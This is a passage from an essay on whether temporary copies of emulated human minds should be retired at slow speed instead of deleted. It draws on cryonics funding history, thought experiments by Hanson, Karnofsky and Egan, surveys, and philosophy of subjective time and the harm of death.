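Perry (1992), a history by a cryonicist who later looked after frozen patients himself, describes how badly this went at first. Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, bought an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and in May 1970 put a capsule containing four bodies in it. Relatives had stopped paying, and Nelson said he kept the capsule cold for another year and a half. Perry concludes that he then let the bodies thaw without telling anyone.

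A second capsule, holding three bodies, had failed by about 1974, and Nelson's operation ended in 1979, when the last two bodies thawed. All nine people stored at Chatsworth were lost. Nelson told a reporter, "There was no money." Relatives sued, and a court found him liable for fraud.

Chatsworth was typical of the time. Perry counts 17 documented freezings up to 1973, all but one of which failed. Most depended on continuing payments from relatives, who lost interest, moved away or ran out of money. The exception was James Bedford, frozen in 1967, whose devoted son kept him at a series of locations before transferring him to the cryonics organization Alcor. Inside Science reports that an examination in 1991 found no obvious deterioration.

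Storage also failed for reasons other than money. Nicholas DeBlasio, a policeman, looked after his wife's body in a similar vault in New Jersey, but checked the capsule only every seven weeks, when it was nearly out of liquid nitrogen. Its lid iced over, someone damaged the capsule while breaking the ice, and after repeated failures he gave up in 1980. A retired em would similarly depend on someone to replace failed disks before the last good copy was lost.

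These cases are a strong warning against letting a retiree depend on monthly payments from its original or its clan. They are less relevant to a retiree with its own fund. An em also has a better fallback than a frozen body does, because an operator who runs short of money can stop it, store an archive copy cheaply and restart it later. In cryonics, a partial equivalent is keeping only the head. Perry reports that this saved several patients whose funding had run out, and that none of the failures he describes involved a patient stored this way.

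Perry mainly advises leaving frozen people in the care of those who have arranged to be frozen themselves. This supports Hanson's view that people protect a system they expect to need, and suggests that retirees would be safer with a clan whose members all plan to retire than with a charity or a former employer.

Later cryonics organizations asked for the money in advance. *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* describes a lump sum that each patient pays into a common fund, whose interest is meant to cover rent, liquid nitrogen and staff for decades or even centuries. This is almost the same arrangement as a slow retiree's fund. By late 1991, the fund held nearly a million dollars. According to Alcor, the board then decided the fund needed better protection, partly because anyone suing another part of the organization might go after it. Alcor therefore set up a separate Patient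 Care Trust in 1997.

Alcor's trust has survived, with some luck. *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* reports that by 2010 Alcor was withdrawing an unsustainable 5 percent of it a year because some patients had paid too little. An unexpected bequest then doubled the trust's value, and withdrawals fell to 2.5 percent. By 2022 the trust held $17.3 million, according to *A Mathematical Model of Alcor’s Economic Survival*. Alcor now asks for at least $220,000 to preserve a whole body or $80,000 for a head. Gifts still matter to Alcor itself. A newsletter quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* describes a strong year of fundraising in 2025 and a plan to build a similar endowment for operating costs.

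A shared fund for retired ems could have the same weakness. If most retirees are recent, their payments can hide that earlier ones paid too little, and the shortfall might show only when growth slows. The trust's history is also only a mild test of political risk. It has operated for less than 30 years, which a milli-em would experience as less than 11 days, in one country that had no revolution or war on its territory during that time.

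Some cryonics customers leave a fortune in trust for themselves. If revival turns out to be impossible, a court would review the trust, and the money might go to a charity named in its terms. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* asks who decides that revival is impossible. A retiree that takes minutes to answer a simple question could still answer eventually, unlike a frozen person, but it could face a similar dispute over whether it still counts as alive, especially if somebody else would inherit its fund.

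Many American states require cemeteries that sell "perpetual care" to put part of the price of each plot into a trust and spend only the income on upkeep. Such a fund can still fail if its managers misuse it. Hollywood Memorial Park, which opened in 1899, went bankrupt in the 1990s with millions of dollars missing from its care fund. New owners bought it in 1998, restored it and renamed it Hollywood Forever. A cemetery can survive years of neglect, but a retired em could do so only as an archive copy on a disk that still worked.

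## Would a temporary copy want to retire? Imagined cases

Slow retirement is worth paying for only if somebody minds the spur being deleted. An original who thinks deleting a spur just loses a few hours of memory has little reason to pay for its retirement, and a spur who agrees has little reason to ask for it. But if deletion is a death, even a very slow life might be worth a lot to the spur. Spurs don't exist, so the arguments rest on imagined cases and a few surveys on related questions.

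### Forgetting a party

Hanson first compared ending a copy to forgetting a party when he was considering a gamble in which an upload makes a copy that will probably fail but might earn a lot of money. People who see that failure as a death will turn the gamble down, while people who see it as a drunken evening they won't remember will take it. Hanson returns to the comparison in a later essay, *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, which Slate Star Codex points to. In his book, he emphasizes choice, writing that ems see a short-lived copy as a part of themselves they choose not to remember.

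The comparison describes the original's situation better than the spur's. Like someone who drank too much at a party, the original wakes up the next day. But only the spur was at the party, and it doesn't wake up.

A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre gives a logical reason to count the spur and the original as two people. If two copies were numerically identical (one and the same thing), one could not die while the other lived. The post compares uploading to an embryo splitting into twins, who start out alike but are two individuals.

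Even so, the death of one of two very similar people might matter less than an ordinary death. In Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Alice, who has just become digital, lists what scares her about death: nobody like her would be left in the world, her plans would come to nothing, and the people who care about her would lose her. None of this happens when a spur ends, because the original is still there. But if these are the only things that matter, retiring the spur instead of deleting it achieves nothing. Someone who wants retirement must care about something else, such as whether the spur's particular stream of experience continues.

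Slate Star Codex describes a scheme in which thousands of copies pool their retirement savings and then all but one, chosen at random, disappear. Their willingness to join could reveal how they view being ended. Suppose that 1,000 spurs can each afford to retire as a milli-em. If they pooled their money, one of them could retire at human speed, with the same total experience per year. Spurs who saw ending as forgetting might prefer the lottery, since the winner would experience a thousand times as much as a milli-em before any collapse, while those who saw it as 999 deaths would presumably keep their own money.

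### What selection would favor

As with low wages, Hanson's argument requires only a few people to accept the party comparison, because selection will favor them. Slate Star Codex adds that it hardly matters whether they are right, because they will volunteer for the short tasks and everyone else will lose the work.

Ronald Bailey, who reviewed Hanson's book for Reason, doubts it would go so smoothly. Every spur would be a fully aware person with its own identity, so he sees a huge potential for conflict. He concedes that rebels could do little, because they would have only enough energy and computing time for their task.

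Selection also acts on what a copy does, which may not match how it feels. A spur that works well for 59 minutes and is terrified for the last minute earns as much as a calm one. Unless the original finds out and stops making spurs, selection doesn't remove the fear. Hanson also expects ems to agree to spend time in simulations they can't tell from reality, and to suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happens. A spur that wanted to refuse a task might do it anyway because it suspected a loyalty test.

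The 1994 essay describes a harsher way to speed up selection. Because an upload can be restarted repeatedly from the same state, an experimenter could try drugs or even torture to see what made it more willing to work. Hanson did not advocate this, but thought that if it worked, someone would probably do it.

### Karnofsky's dialogue

In Karnofsky's second sketch, a digital person with a deadline at work hires a company to make a temporary copy, but only half listens to the explanation. The copy wakes up in a hotel room, joins a video call and sees itself on the screen. The original asks it to write the first half of a report. In the evening it can have dinner with its favorite people at its favorite restaurant. Then it will go to sleep and the original will carry on.

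The copy asks whether this means it will die. The original, reading from the company's notes, compares it to sleep. Perhaps people stop existing every night when they lose consciousness, and a new person wakes up with the same body, memories and friends. The same would be true for the copy, except that the person who wakes up will be missing one day's memories.

This argument assumes that all we need from tomorrow is somebody similar enough to us. But after a normal night, somebody remembers the day before and can build on it, while nobody will remember the copy's day. The person who is supposed to continue the copy's life is already living a different one at the other end of the call.

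A copy might accept the argument and still be afraid. A comment in *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces*, a discussion thread for Karnofsky's essays, quotes a study that compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics with other groups. The monastics were especially firm in denying that the self continues over time. The researchers expected this belief to reduce their fear of death, but the monastics feared death more than any other group did. None of them were long-term meditators, so years of practice might make a difference.

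When the copy asks what happens if it refuses, it learns that it will end that night anyway. It can spend the day in the hotel room or in the few surrounding blocks the company has simulated, but there will be no dinner. The original points out that they both signed up for this. The copy remembers signing up, but says it had pictured itself as the permanent one.

Experience would make this mistake more likely. Someone who has made 300 temporary copies remembers 300 mornings of waking up as the original and none of waking up as the copy. The next copy will have the same memories, so it will be poorly prepared to find that it is the copy. Karnofsky thinks most people would imagine a conversation like this one before agreeing, and that the company should ideally require them to talk it through.

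If the copy still refuses, the original moves on to plan B, which costs extra. If the copy does the work and they meet the deadline, it can retire and live much as before, only very slowly. It won't really notice the slowness, because it will spend its time with other retirees, including copies of most of the important people in its life. It may need a new job and some new friends, as if it had moved to another town. Karnofsky adds in a footnote that spouses would probably have to coordinate their temporary copies so the copies could retire together.

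Coordination would be much harder at the speeds Hanson describes. A kilo-em that retired one calendar week after a friend would remember 19 more years of life than the friend.

The original also can't expect to keep plan B in reserve, because a copy shares the original's memories and so usually knows how much the original is willing to pay. In the sketch, the offer comes as a surprise only because neither of them listened to the briefing. A copy that had listened, and preferred retirement to ending, would refuse until the offer came. The original would then normally have to pay for plan B to get a temporary copy, unless the copy cared enough about the original's finances to go without it.

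The copy in the sketch doesn't want to move, so the original offers a third option, which is to stay at normal speed, more or less as the original's identical twin. The two would have to sort out their jobs and relationships, and neither would be allowed to make a temporary copy again, because they have shown that they aren't suited to it. Karnofsky ends the dialogue before the copy chooses.

Only this option gives the copy a real right to refuse. It requires someone to track who makes copies and enforce the ban, and the extra person must be able to earn a living. That may be realistic in the early transition Karnofsky has in mind, but in Hanson's economy an extra em at working speed would soon run out of money unless someone had a job for it. The ban would also have some of the same effect as Hanson's selection, since only people whose copies cooperate could go on making them.

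### Retirement as payment

The original can't offer much to a spur that will end in an hour. The spur may work hard out of loyalty, since it cares about the same people and projects as the original. But it has nothing to lose, and it can cause trouble without escaping, simply by doing the job badly. Fitch mentions another danger in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson. A spur near the end of its task might secretly break the law on the original's behalf. A spur that expected to retire would be easier to deter, because it could lose its retirement.

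An employer might try to avoid paying for retirement by deleting any spur that refused and starting another from the same archive copy, perhaps with a more persuasive introduction. If each refusal took five minutes, 12 refusals would cost about as much as retiring one spur as a milli-em in an economy that doubles monthly. Retiring it as a micro-em would cost far less than a single refusal, so the employer would save money by offering this at the start.

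It is less clear how much a spur would want to retire this way. Hanson told Fitch that many people are indignant when he describes a spur as being erased, but object much less when he says it will retire to a slower speed. He thinks they are then too accepting, because ems would resent the loss of status.

The spur must also believe the promise. It does its work first, and afterward it may run a million times slower than the em that owes it a retirement. It might not notice if the promise were broken. It would never notice if an operator deleted it, and it would notice being slowed tenfold or paused for a year only if it compared its own time with an outside clock.

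Hanson's 1994 essay suggests two ways to enforce loan repayment. Lenders could turn down any upload whose family included a copy that had deliberately defaulted, or they could lend to the family as a whole. Clans could use the first method to enforce retirement promises, by refusing to do business with any clan that had cheated its spurs. This would work only if other clans found out about the cheating and cared about it.

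Later spurs would normally remember a broken promise, but a dishonest employer could prevent this by making each new spur from an archive copy saved before the first broken promise. That spur would have no reason to be suspicious. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copying history, and a careful spur would check those records before starting work.

### *Permutation City*

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) imagines the opposite problem, copies that don't want to keep running. At the start, Paul Durham wakes up in a simulated apartment and realizes that he is the fifth digital copy of himself. The first four all ended themselves within 15 subjective minutes. The original Durham reran them hundreds of times with changes to their surroundings, hoping to make them want to stay. Hanson warned about similar experiments in the same year.

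At first, the copy sees ending much as Hanson's ems do. It tells itself that it is a dream that will soon be forgotten, and it avoids getting dressed because ordinary actions might make it take itself seriously. Then it tries to end itself and finds that the original has disabled the exit. After it takes a shower, eats breakfast and feels the sun on its face, it is no longer sure it wants to end. If real copies were like this, a spur that had lived for an hour might accept ending more easily than one that had lived for a day. The dinner that Karnofsky's original offers the copy as a consolation could likewise make ending harder to accept.

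The story also gives a reason not to rely on the original's promises. Durham would never have agreed to the scan without an exit, but he removed it afterward, when he no longer had anything to fear from the copy's future. The copy is ashamed, because it recognizes the reasoning as its own, and it is sure that Durham could never have done this to anyone else. Having the same character and memories as Durham didn't protect the copy, because their interests now differed. A spur that relied on its original to pay for retirement later would be taking a similar risk.

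The copy can bargain because Durham needs its help with his research, and it offers to cooperate as an equal partner. But it runs 17 times slower than he does, so his answer reaches it as a squeak, followed by a slowed-down replay, and he is visibly impatient while he waits. Relatives of other copies seldom visit, because an afternoon together takes half a week of the visitor's time. The speed ratio between a kilo-em and a milli-em is almost 60,000 times larger than the ratio between Durham and his copy.

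Copies in the novel are slow because computing is scarce. Even the richest run 17 times slower than humans, and most of them live on trust funds that own their hardware. Poorer copies buy computing on a world market, where it goes to the highest bidder. They move around the globe to wherever it is cheapest, and when they can't afford any, they wait in storage until the price falls. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, uses the novel's phrase "economics of ontology" to describe how a copy's existence depends on financial transactions.

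In Hanson's scenario, ems slow down because they can't get work, but in Egan's a copy can also lose its work because it has slowed down, and then it can't earn enough to speed up again. A retiree whose savings didn't keep up with hardware rents would be in the same position, even if its skills were still valuable.

Some of the poorer copies meet in "slow clubs", where everyone runs at the speed of the slowest person present. The retirement community in Karnofsky's dialogue is similar, but its members live there permanently. Peer, one of Egan's characters, gives up all contact with the outside world. Farnell notes that Peer decides even one computing step per millennium would make no difference to him. A newly retired spur would probably find such indifference harder, because only an hour or so earlier it would have left behind a family still running at working speed.

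### From stories to surveys

In Egan's novel, about 15 percent of copies of old or terminally ill people choose to end themselves soon after waking, and every copy of a young and healthy person has done so. Egan made these figures up to suit the plot, so they aren't evidence of how often real copies would make that choice.

Stories are useful for finding weak points in an argument. Karnofsky's copy and Egan's both remember agreeing to the arrangement, and both object as soon as they learn that they are the copies. Someone who thinks an original's consent is enough has to explain why it should bind a copy that now has different interests.

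Stories can also persuade people without giving evidence. Hanson told Fitch that readers who enjoy the details of a story often find its main idea more plausible, even when the details don't support it. Karnofsky's dialogue could have this effect, since he wrote it to make digital people easier to imagine.

Surveys at least measure what real people think, though the available ones cover slightly different cases. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a 2020 survey of academic philosophers. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 54 percent of the 1,016 who answered a question on mind uploading leaned toward calling it death, and 27 percent toward survival. Philosophers were more evenly split on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40 percent leaning toward death and 35 percent toward survival. So some of them may object to uploading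 more because of the computer than because of the copying. In both questions the original is gone, but a spur's original is still alive.

Not everyone wants to live forever. Mou and Lan (2025), in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*, asked 462 young Chinese adults how they felt about death and immortality, both physical and digital. Physical immortality drew the most negative responses, while feelings about digital immortality were mixed. In a study of 1,007 people, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that moral approval of mind uploading was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered.

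More Americans seem to favor preventing digital minds than protecting them. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 69 percent of US adults supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023, while 38 percent supported legal rights for it. The questions were about AI in general, and people might feel differently about a copy of someone they knew.

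None of these surveys offered a choice between ending a copy and slowing it down. Even if one had, the answers might not apply to ems, because the few people who became ems would be unusual. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the first ems would be people who had agreed to that. Most of them would presumably see uploading as survival, and they might accept ending a spur more easily than most people would. But he told Fitch that employers would soon want younger, more flexible minds, and that companies would ask parents to let them scan promising children. Those children would not have made the choice themselves, so there would be less reason to expect their ems to share the first ems' views about death.

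## What a slow life is worth to the one who lives it

A milli-em needs 1,000 calendar days, or almost three years, to live through one subjective day. If the day is pleasant, it might be worth as much to the em as any other pleasant day, or as much as almost three pleasant years, depending on whether welfare is measured in subjective or calendar time.

### Subjective or calendar time

The blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) compares a pain that lasts five minutes with one that lasts ten minutes while time seems to pass twice as fast. For humans, felt time and clock time rarely differ by much, so ordinary ethics has no settled answer about which pain is worse.

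In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky propose a principle of subjective rate of time, which holds that if the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. They state the principle without arguing for it, and illustrate it with an upload sentenced to four years in prison. Four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years for a kilo-em but 35 subjective hours for a milli-em.

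Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from the impression of time. On a stimulant, an hour can seem longer even though the brain is probably computing at about its usual speed. A slow retiree is in the opposite position, because its computing has slowed a thousandfold but a subjective hour still seems as long as it did before.

Jason Schukraft argued for counting felt time in a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research group that wanted to compare the welfare of different animals. Two people can receive the same electric shock and feel different amounts of pain, and the pain matters morally, not the strength of the shock. Schukraft saw no reason to treat duration differently. He meant duration as the subject feels it at the time, not as they remember it later, since a stubbed toe hurts just as much if the person later forgets it.

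The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replies in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* that Schukraft's analogy supports less than it seems to. When someone touches a hot stove, the intensity of the pain matters more than the heat of the stove, and how long the pain lasts matters more than how long the hand touches the stove, but a clock can measure both of those durations.

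Mogensen gives the full argument in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025). He examines two theories of what makes time feel long or short and finds that neither explains why the feeling should matter.

According to one theory, time feels slow when our thoughts run fast compared with the events around us. This fits reports from accidents. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop. Mogensen doubts that a pain is worse just because the sufferer's thoughts run faster than the surroundings, and slow retirement gives his doubt some support. A retiree in a virtual world slowed to match its thoughts has the usual ratio of thoughts to events, but if it looked out at the real world, everything would rush past. It would be strange if looking out made its day much less valuable.

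The other theory divides experience into frames, like a film, and measures felt time by the number of frames. Mogensen objects that some minds might experience things continuously, with no frames to count. He can see why more frames would make a pain worse if unconscious gaps separated them, since extra frames might fill some of the gaps. But then the pain would be worse because it took up more calendar time.

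Many people still find it obvious that speed makes no difference. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record everything in a woman's nervous system throughout her life, and that a computer later replays the recording as a simulation. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but the simulated women have exactly the same experiences. If they can't tell their lives apart, it seems that neither life can be better than the other.

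Mogensen replies that experiences can differ in value even when they are impossible to tell apart. He compares a perfectly steady pain that lasts one second with one that lasts two. Every moment of the first matches some moment of the second, yet the second is worse. This is a good objection to relying on what the subject can tell, but it doesn't settle the case of a slow em. In a brain running at its usual speed, the two-second pain involves twice as much activity as the one-second pain, so it is also longer in subjective time. But in the slow simulation, the same activity is spread over more time.

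A commenter on Mogensen (2023), the draft version, argues similarly without mentioning computers that if two identical brains go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other, any plausible theory should give their experiences the same value. Mogensen answers that he was only rejecting particular arguments for that view. He offers no argument for calendar time, and gives some credence to the idea that neither measure matters in itself.

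*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, defends the subjective measure with an example from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Customers in an arcade put on a headset, live an entire human life and take the headset off a few minutes later. The thesis rejects as implausible the idea that a life full of love, grief and work would count for only those few minutes.

The thesis also puts the disagreement into a formula. Let E(t) be how good an experience is at calendar time t. Someone who counts calendar time adds up

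∫ E(t) dt

while someone who counts subjective time adds up

∫ E(t)·T′(t) dt

where T′(t) is the rate at which the subject's own time passes. For a milli-em, T′ is 1/1,000. If its day is steadily pleasant, the first sum equals 1,000 ordinary pleasant days and the second equals one.

The author chooses the second on the grounds that welfare is good because it is good for someone, so we should measure how much of it there is per unit of the person's mental life. Mogensen objects that this identifies the person with their thoughts, when they could equally well be their feelings. The author replies that we don't measure anything else in a brain this way. A brain running at half speed still fires the same number of neurons to have the same thought, although each firing takes longer.

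The way an em runs gives another reason to prefer subjective time. The table shows what one pleasant subjective day is worth to a milli-em, in ordinary pleasant days. It assumes that the constant milli-em shares its processors with a million others, and that the other milli-em runs in bursts at a thousand times human speed.

| What counts | Constant running | Running in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time | 1 | 1 |
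| All the calendar time the experience spans | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Only the time when processors are working on it | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The last row follows a suggestion by a commenter on Mogensen's summary. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the delay between signals without slowing the signals themselves, and the commenter thinks these delays matter no more than periods of unconsciousness. If the delays do matter, two retirees with identical experiences could differ in welfare by a factor of a million because their operators scheduled the work differently.

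A retiree might also experience nothing if consciousness depends on physical timing, a possibility that Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*. They quote a puzzle about a computation paused for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. Either the experience stretches across the gap or the subject feels nothing during it, and we can't tell which from standard models of computing, because they count steps rather than seconds. The paper treats this mainly as a reason to add timing to those models, not to give up on digital minds. But if timing matters, running in short bursts at human speed is safer than running constantly at a thousandth of it.

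Overall, the case for subjective time is stronger. Mogensen shows that some popular arguments for it fail, but calendar time gives much stranger results when an operator can choose a mind's speed.

### The life that ending takes away

Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) argues that death is bad for us because of the good life it takes away, not because being dead is unpleasant. Philosophers call this the deprivation account. Ben Bradley defends a precise version in *Well-Being and Death* (2009), in which a death is bad for someone to the extent that the life they would have had otherwise is more valuable than the life they actually had.

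For an em that would otherwise have retired, this means that

harm of ending = value of a subjective hour × expected subjective hours of retirement

At the highest risk in the survival estimates, a milli-em can expect 17.5 subjective hours and a micro-em about a minute. On the deprivation account, deleting the milli-em is about as bad for it as dying 17.5 hours early is for a human, if an hour of life is equally good for both. If the risk is only 1 percent a year, deletion deprives the milli-em of an expected 37 subjective days.

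Nagel also observed that almost nobody would care whether they died at once or fell into a coma and died 20 years later without waking. Existing for longer has no value by itself, so it makes no difference that the milli-em's 17.5 hours of experience take two calendar years.

The result depends on whether anyone would have paid to keep the em running at working speed. At a thousand times human speed, it would have had another 2,000 subjective years in those two years, so losing its place at working speed takes away a million times as much life as losing its retirement. If nobody would have paid for those years, an operator who deletes the em takes away only the slow life.

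Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) adds that a future matters less to someone who has weak psychological ties to it, which is one reason he thinks death is less bad for a newborn than for a young adult. A retiree's ties to its next few hours are very strong, because it will have the same memories, friends and plans. So McMahan's adjustment would hardly reduce the value of a short retirement, though it might reduce that of a very long one.

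Seventeen more hours may be worth having, even though that is a short time. A spur that had worked for an hour would gain many times the length of its separate life so far, and many people would pay a lot for one more day. The bigger problem is that the retiree can't count on getting even seventeen hours. If it sleeps for eight subjective hours, 11 months pass outside, and at the same risk it has a 37 percent chance of never waking up.

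### What a count of hours leaves out

Some of the things people want more life for take longer than a day. A milli-em would need 228 calendar years to write a book that takes 2,000 subjective hours. Research would be even more frustrating, because for every hour the milli-em spends on a problem, kilo-ems have more than a subjective century to solve it first.

The retiree may care more about whether the work gets done than about doing it. The commenter on Mogensen's draft points out that many people want to marry, raise children or see less suffering in the world, and that running at a different speed doesn't obviously make such wishes more or less important. If welfare consists of getting what we want, a spur whose original finishes the project may lose little by ending. Retirement would let it find out how the project went. A project that takes a kilo-em ten subjective years is finished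 in less than four calendar days, which a retired milli-em would experience as about five minutes.

A slow em would find it much harder to keep in touch with faster friends. If a milli-em takes one minute to answer a letter, its kilo-em friend waits almost two years for the reply, and might change jobs or marry in the meantime. Even a devoted friend would probably write less and less often.

The milli-em wouldn't have to wait long for company, though. A kilo-em with a century-long career finishes it within 53 minutes of the milli-em's time. Friends and relatives who then retire at the same speed would bring up to a century of memories that the retiree doesn't share. Copies who retire together avoid this gap. A spur that retires alone might do better to go into storage until its friends are ready to retire.

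A spur could also live with other copies of the same em. An em that made one spur a day for a century and retired them all would have 36,500 retired spurs. They would understand each other very well at first, but they would have little news to share, and they might all miss the same spouse. A retirement home like the one Karnofsky imagines, with copies of different people who already know each other, would probably be better.

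A milli-em would also see a lot of history. In one subjective hour, it could read the headlines from more than a century of kilo-em life. It would understand less and less of what it read, especially if its mind was already inflexible when it retired. Some people would enjoy this anyway, but an em that mainly wants to know how things turn out can see more of the future by skipping ahead.

*The Ghosts Of Em* notes that people talk about being alive as a matter of degree, and call someone with more energy, awareness or influence "more alive". A slow retiree would seem less alive to its former colleagues. But it could have an ordinary, lively evening with retirees running at the same speed. Whether its low status spoils that evening depends on how much it still cares what working ems think of it.

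### Waiting in storage

An em with a retirement fund can become an archive copy, let the fund grow and run later. On the deprivation account, the wait itself does no harm. Nagel wrote that if we could ever freeze people without shortening their conscious lives, it would be wrong to pity them for being temporarily out of circulation.

Suppose that an em's savings would buy H subjective hours today. The savings earn a yearly return i, after allowing for any rise in hardware rents, and the yearly risk of destruction is h. If the em waits t years and then spends everything, it can expect

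H · e^((i − h)·t)

subjective hours. If it instead lives slowly on the returns, starting now, it can expect H·i/h. When i is higher than h, the first figure grows for as long as the em waits, so storage eventually overtakes slow running. This takes

t = ln(i/h) / (i − h)

years. If savings double every month and h is 0.5, it takes a little over four months.

The next table assumes the same growth and risk, and an em who starts with enough money to retire as a milli-em. That money would buy 1.05 hours at working speed. After the wait, the em runs at a thousand times human speed until the money is gone.

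| Plan | Chance of reaching the date | Subjective life if it does | Expected subjective life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run slowly from today | – | – | 17.5 hours |
| Wait 3 months | 88% | 8.4 hours | 7.4 hours |
| Wait 6 months | 78% | 2.8 days | 2.2 days |
| Wait 1 year | 61% | 180 days | 109 days |
| Wait 18 months | 47% | 32 years | 15 years |

The table leaves out the rent on disk space, which would take no more than about 0.1 percent of the fund at any base speed in Hanson's range.

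If savings take 15 years to double and the risk is the same, the em should spend the money at once. Its savings would grow by less than 5 percent in the first year, while it would have a 39 percent chance of being destroyed. If the risk were only 1 percent a year, waiting would again be worthwhile, but expected life would take 19 years to double.

If Hanson is right that an era lasts about ten doublings, faster growth also brings more risk, and the two partly cancel out. Storage then overtakes slow running after a little more than three doublings, whether a doubling takes a month or 15 years.

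Under the formula, waiting another month is always better as long as returns stay higher than the risk, so an em that followed it would never run. Its expected life would keep growing while its chance of having any life shrank toward zero. Most people would want to stop waiting well before that. One reason is that the second century of a retirement may be worth less than the first. For example, if the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, waiting is worthwhile only when returns are more than twice the risk. With monthly doubling, returns are about 17 times the risk, so a retiree would need some other reason to stop, such as a fixed date or a sign that growth is slowing.

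The milli-em could also combine the two plans, to be sure of some life now while keeping the chance of much more later. Suppose it runs at one two-thousandth of human speed, half of what it can afford, and reinvests the rest of its returns. It lives for 4.4 hours in the first year and, if it survives, ends the year with enough savings for another 90 days at working speed, half of what it would have had after a full year in storage.

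Counting calendar time would reverse the ranking. A constant milli-em can then expect two years of experience, while 180 subjective days at a thousand times human speed last 4.3 hours. The choice of clock matters more for this decision than for any other practical one.

### Reasons to run anyway

An em in storage gains nothing unless somebody restarts it. The clan might forget, the operator might go out of business, or a court might decide that revival is no longer possible, as could also happen with trusts set up for cryonically frozen people. A manager who earns a yearly share of the fund would have a reason to delay the restart. A firm restart date in the contract would help, especially if somebody other than the manager had to enforce it.

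With monthly doubling, these dangers would have to be very large to change which option is better. An em stored for a year can expect about 150 times as much life as it would get from running slowly, so storage is better on average even if the em has only a 1 in 100 chance of being restarted. With slower growth, a moderate chance of being forgotten could make slow running the better choice.

However, an average may be a poor guide for an em with only one life. A milli-em that starts running today will almost certainly get its first subjective hour, while an archived em with a 1 percent chance of revival will almost certainly get nothing. A cautious em could reasonably choose to run slowly rather than be archived.

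A running em can also look after its own interests, though not very well. A milli-em can check its accounts, complain about its landlord and notice if friends stop writing. It can't react quickly, and a micro-em would have less than three subjective seconds a month for all of this.

An archived em could supervise its fund better by occasionally waking up at working speed. Suppose it runs for six subjective minutes at the end of each month to check the accounts and change its instructions. If the fund doubles every month, the first inspection would cost about 5 percent of it, and later ones a shrinking share. Together they would reduce the fund's eventual size by less than 10 percent. A milli-em has more time, about 44 subjective minutes a month, but it can't concentrate it on the day when something goes wrong.

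A running em might have stronger legal rights than a stored one. Lawmakers could treat a mind that answers questions as a person, and a file on a disk as property or as the remains of someone who has died. An em's heirs would benefit if the file counted as remains. If the law required only some recent activity, the monthly inspections might be enough, but an em can't be sure what the law will require a year from now, because kilo-ems will have experienced 1,000 years of politics by then.

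Some moral views also favor running an em slowly over archiving it. According to a summary of Bostrom's *Desire, time and ethical weight* (2006), the weight of a desire depends on how long it lasts in subjective time, and a desire that exists only while its owner is unconscious has no weight. An archived em's wish to wake up might then not count while it was in storage. But it would be hard to accept that the same wish doesn't count in a patient under anesthetic. The deprivation account better explains why it would be wrong to delete the em or kill the patient, since either would lose the life they were going to have.

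### New minds instead of retirees

Someone who wants as much good life as possible might question spending the money on retirees at all, because the hardware that runs a million milli-ems could instead run one new kilo-em or a thousand new minds at human speed.

These choices all produce about the same amount of life. Well above base speed, a subjective hour takes about the same amount of computing at any speed, so the hardware provides about 1,000 subjective hours every calendar hour. Each calendar year, it can give a million retirees 8.8 subjective hours each or a thousand new minds a subjective year each. If all hours are equally good, both uses have the same total value.

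New minds might enjoy their hours more than Hanson's retirees, who are set in their ways, because new minds can still learn, start projects and make friends. A new mind also has time for things that take more than a day. But a career em that retires needs no training, no longer has to work and may have most of its friends nearby. A new mind will also need a retirement or an ending eventually, so replacing retirees only postpones the problem.

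*The Subject in Subjective Time* contrasts two views of welfare that help to explain why replacing one mind with another seems wrong to many people. On the "container" view, what matters is the amount of welfare in the world, and people are like buckets that hold it. On the "subject" view, people matter first, and welfare is good because it is good for them. The thesis mentions the philosopher Gerald Cohen's argument that we have reason to preserve valuable things themselves, not just the amount of value. Similarly, most people wouldn't feel neutral about killing someone and creating an equally happy baby in their place. Unlike a mind that is never created, a retiree already exists and will lose something if it ends.

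This reply is weaker for spurs than for other retirees. It depends on how deep the difference between people is, and the thesis's author doubts that the difference is very deep. If a spur and its original are almost the same subject, the original's continued life already preserves most of what matters. Someone who holds the subject view could then support retirement more strongly for the last copy of an aging em than for a spur.

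Taking existing minds seriously also requires some control over how many there are. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload that wants as large a clan as possible. Its copies share the wish and keep copying themselves until they can't pay for electricity. Most rich societies let people decide how many children to have and also provide for children whose parents can't. A population that can double within hours couldn't keep both policies for long. A right to slow retirement would have the same problem if it applied to every copy anyone chose to make. Requiring people to pay into the fund for a copy's retirement before making the copy would solve this.

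### Bad retirements and the right to end them

Retirement can also be worse than deletion. Even in comfortable virtual surroundings, an em could be lonely, bored, ashamed of its status or stuck with people it dislikes. A spur that knows a secret may have to live in isolation. A faulty model could leave an em in constant pain. On the deprivation account, ending such a life would be good for the em if nothing better lay ahead.

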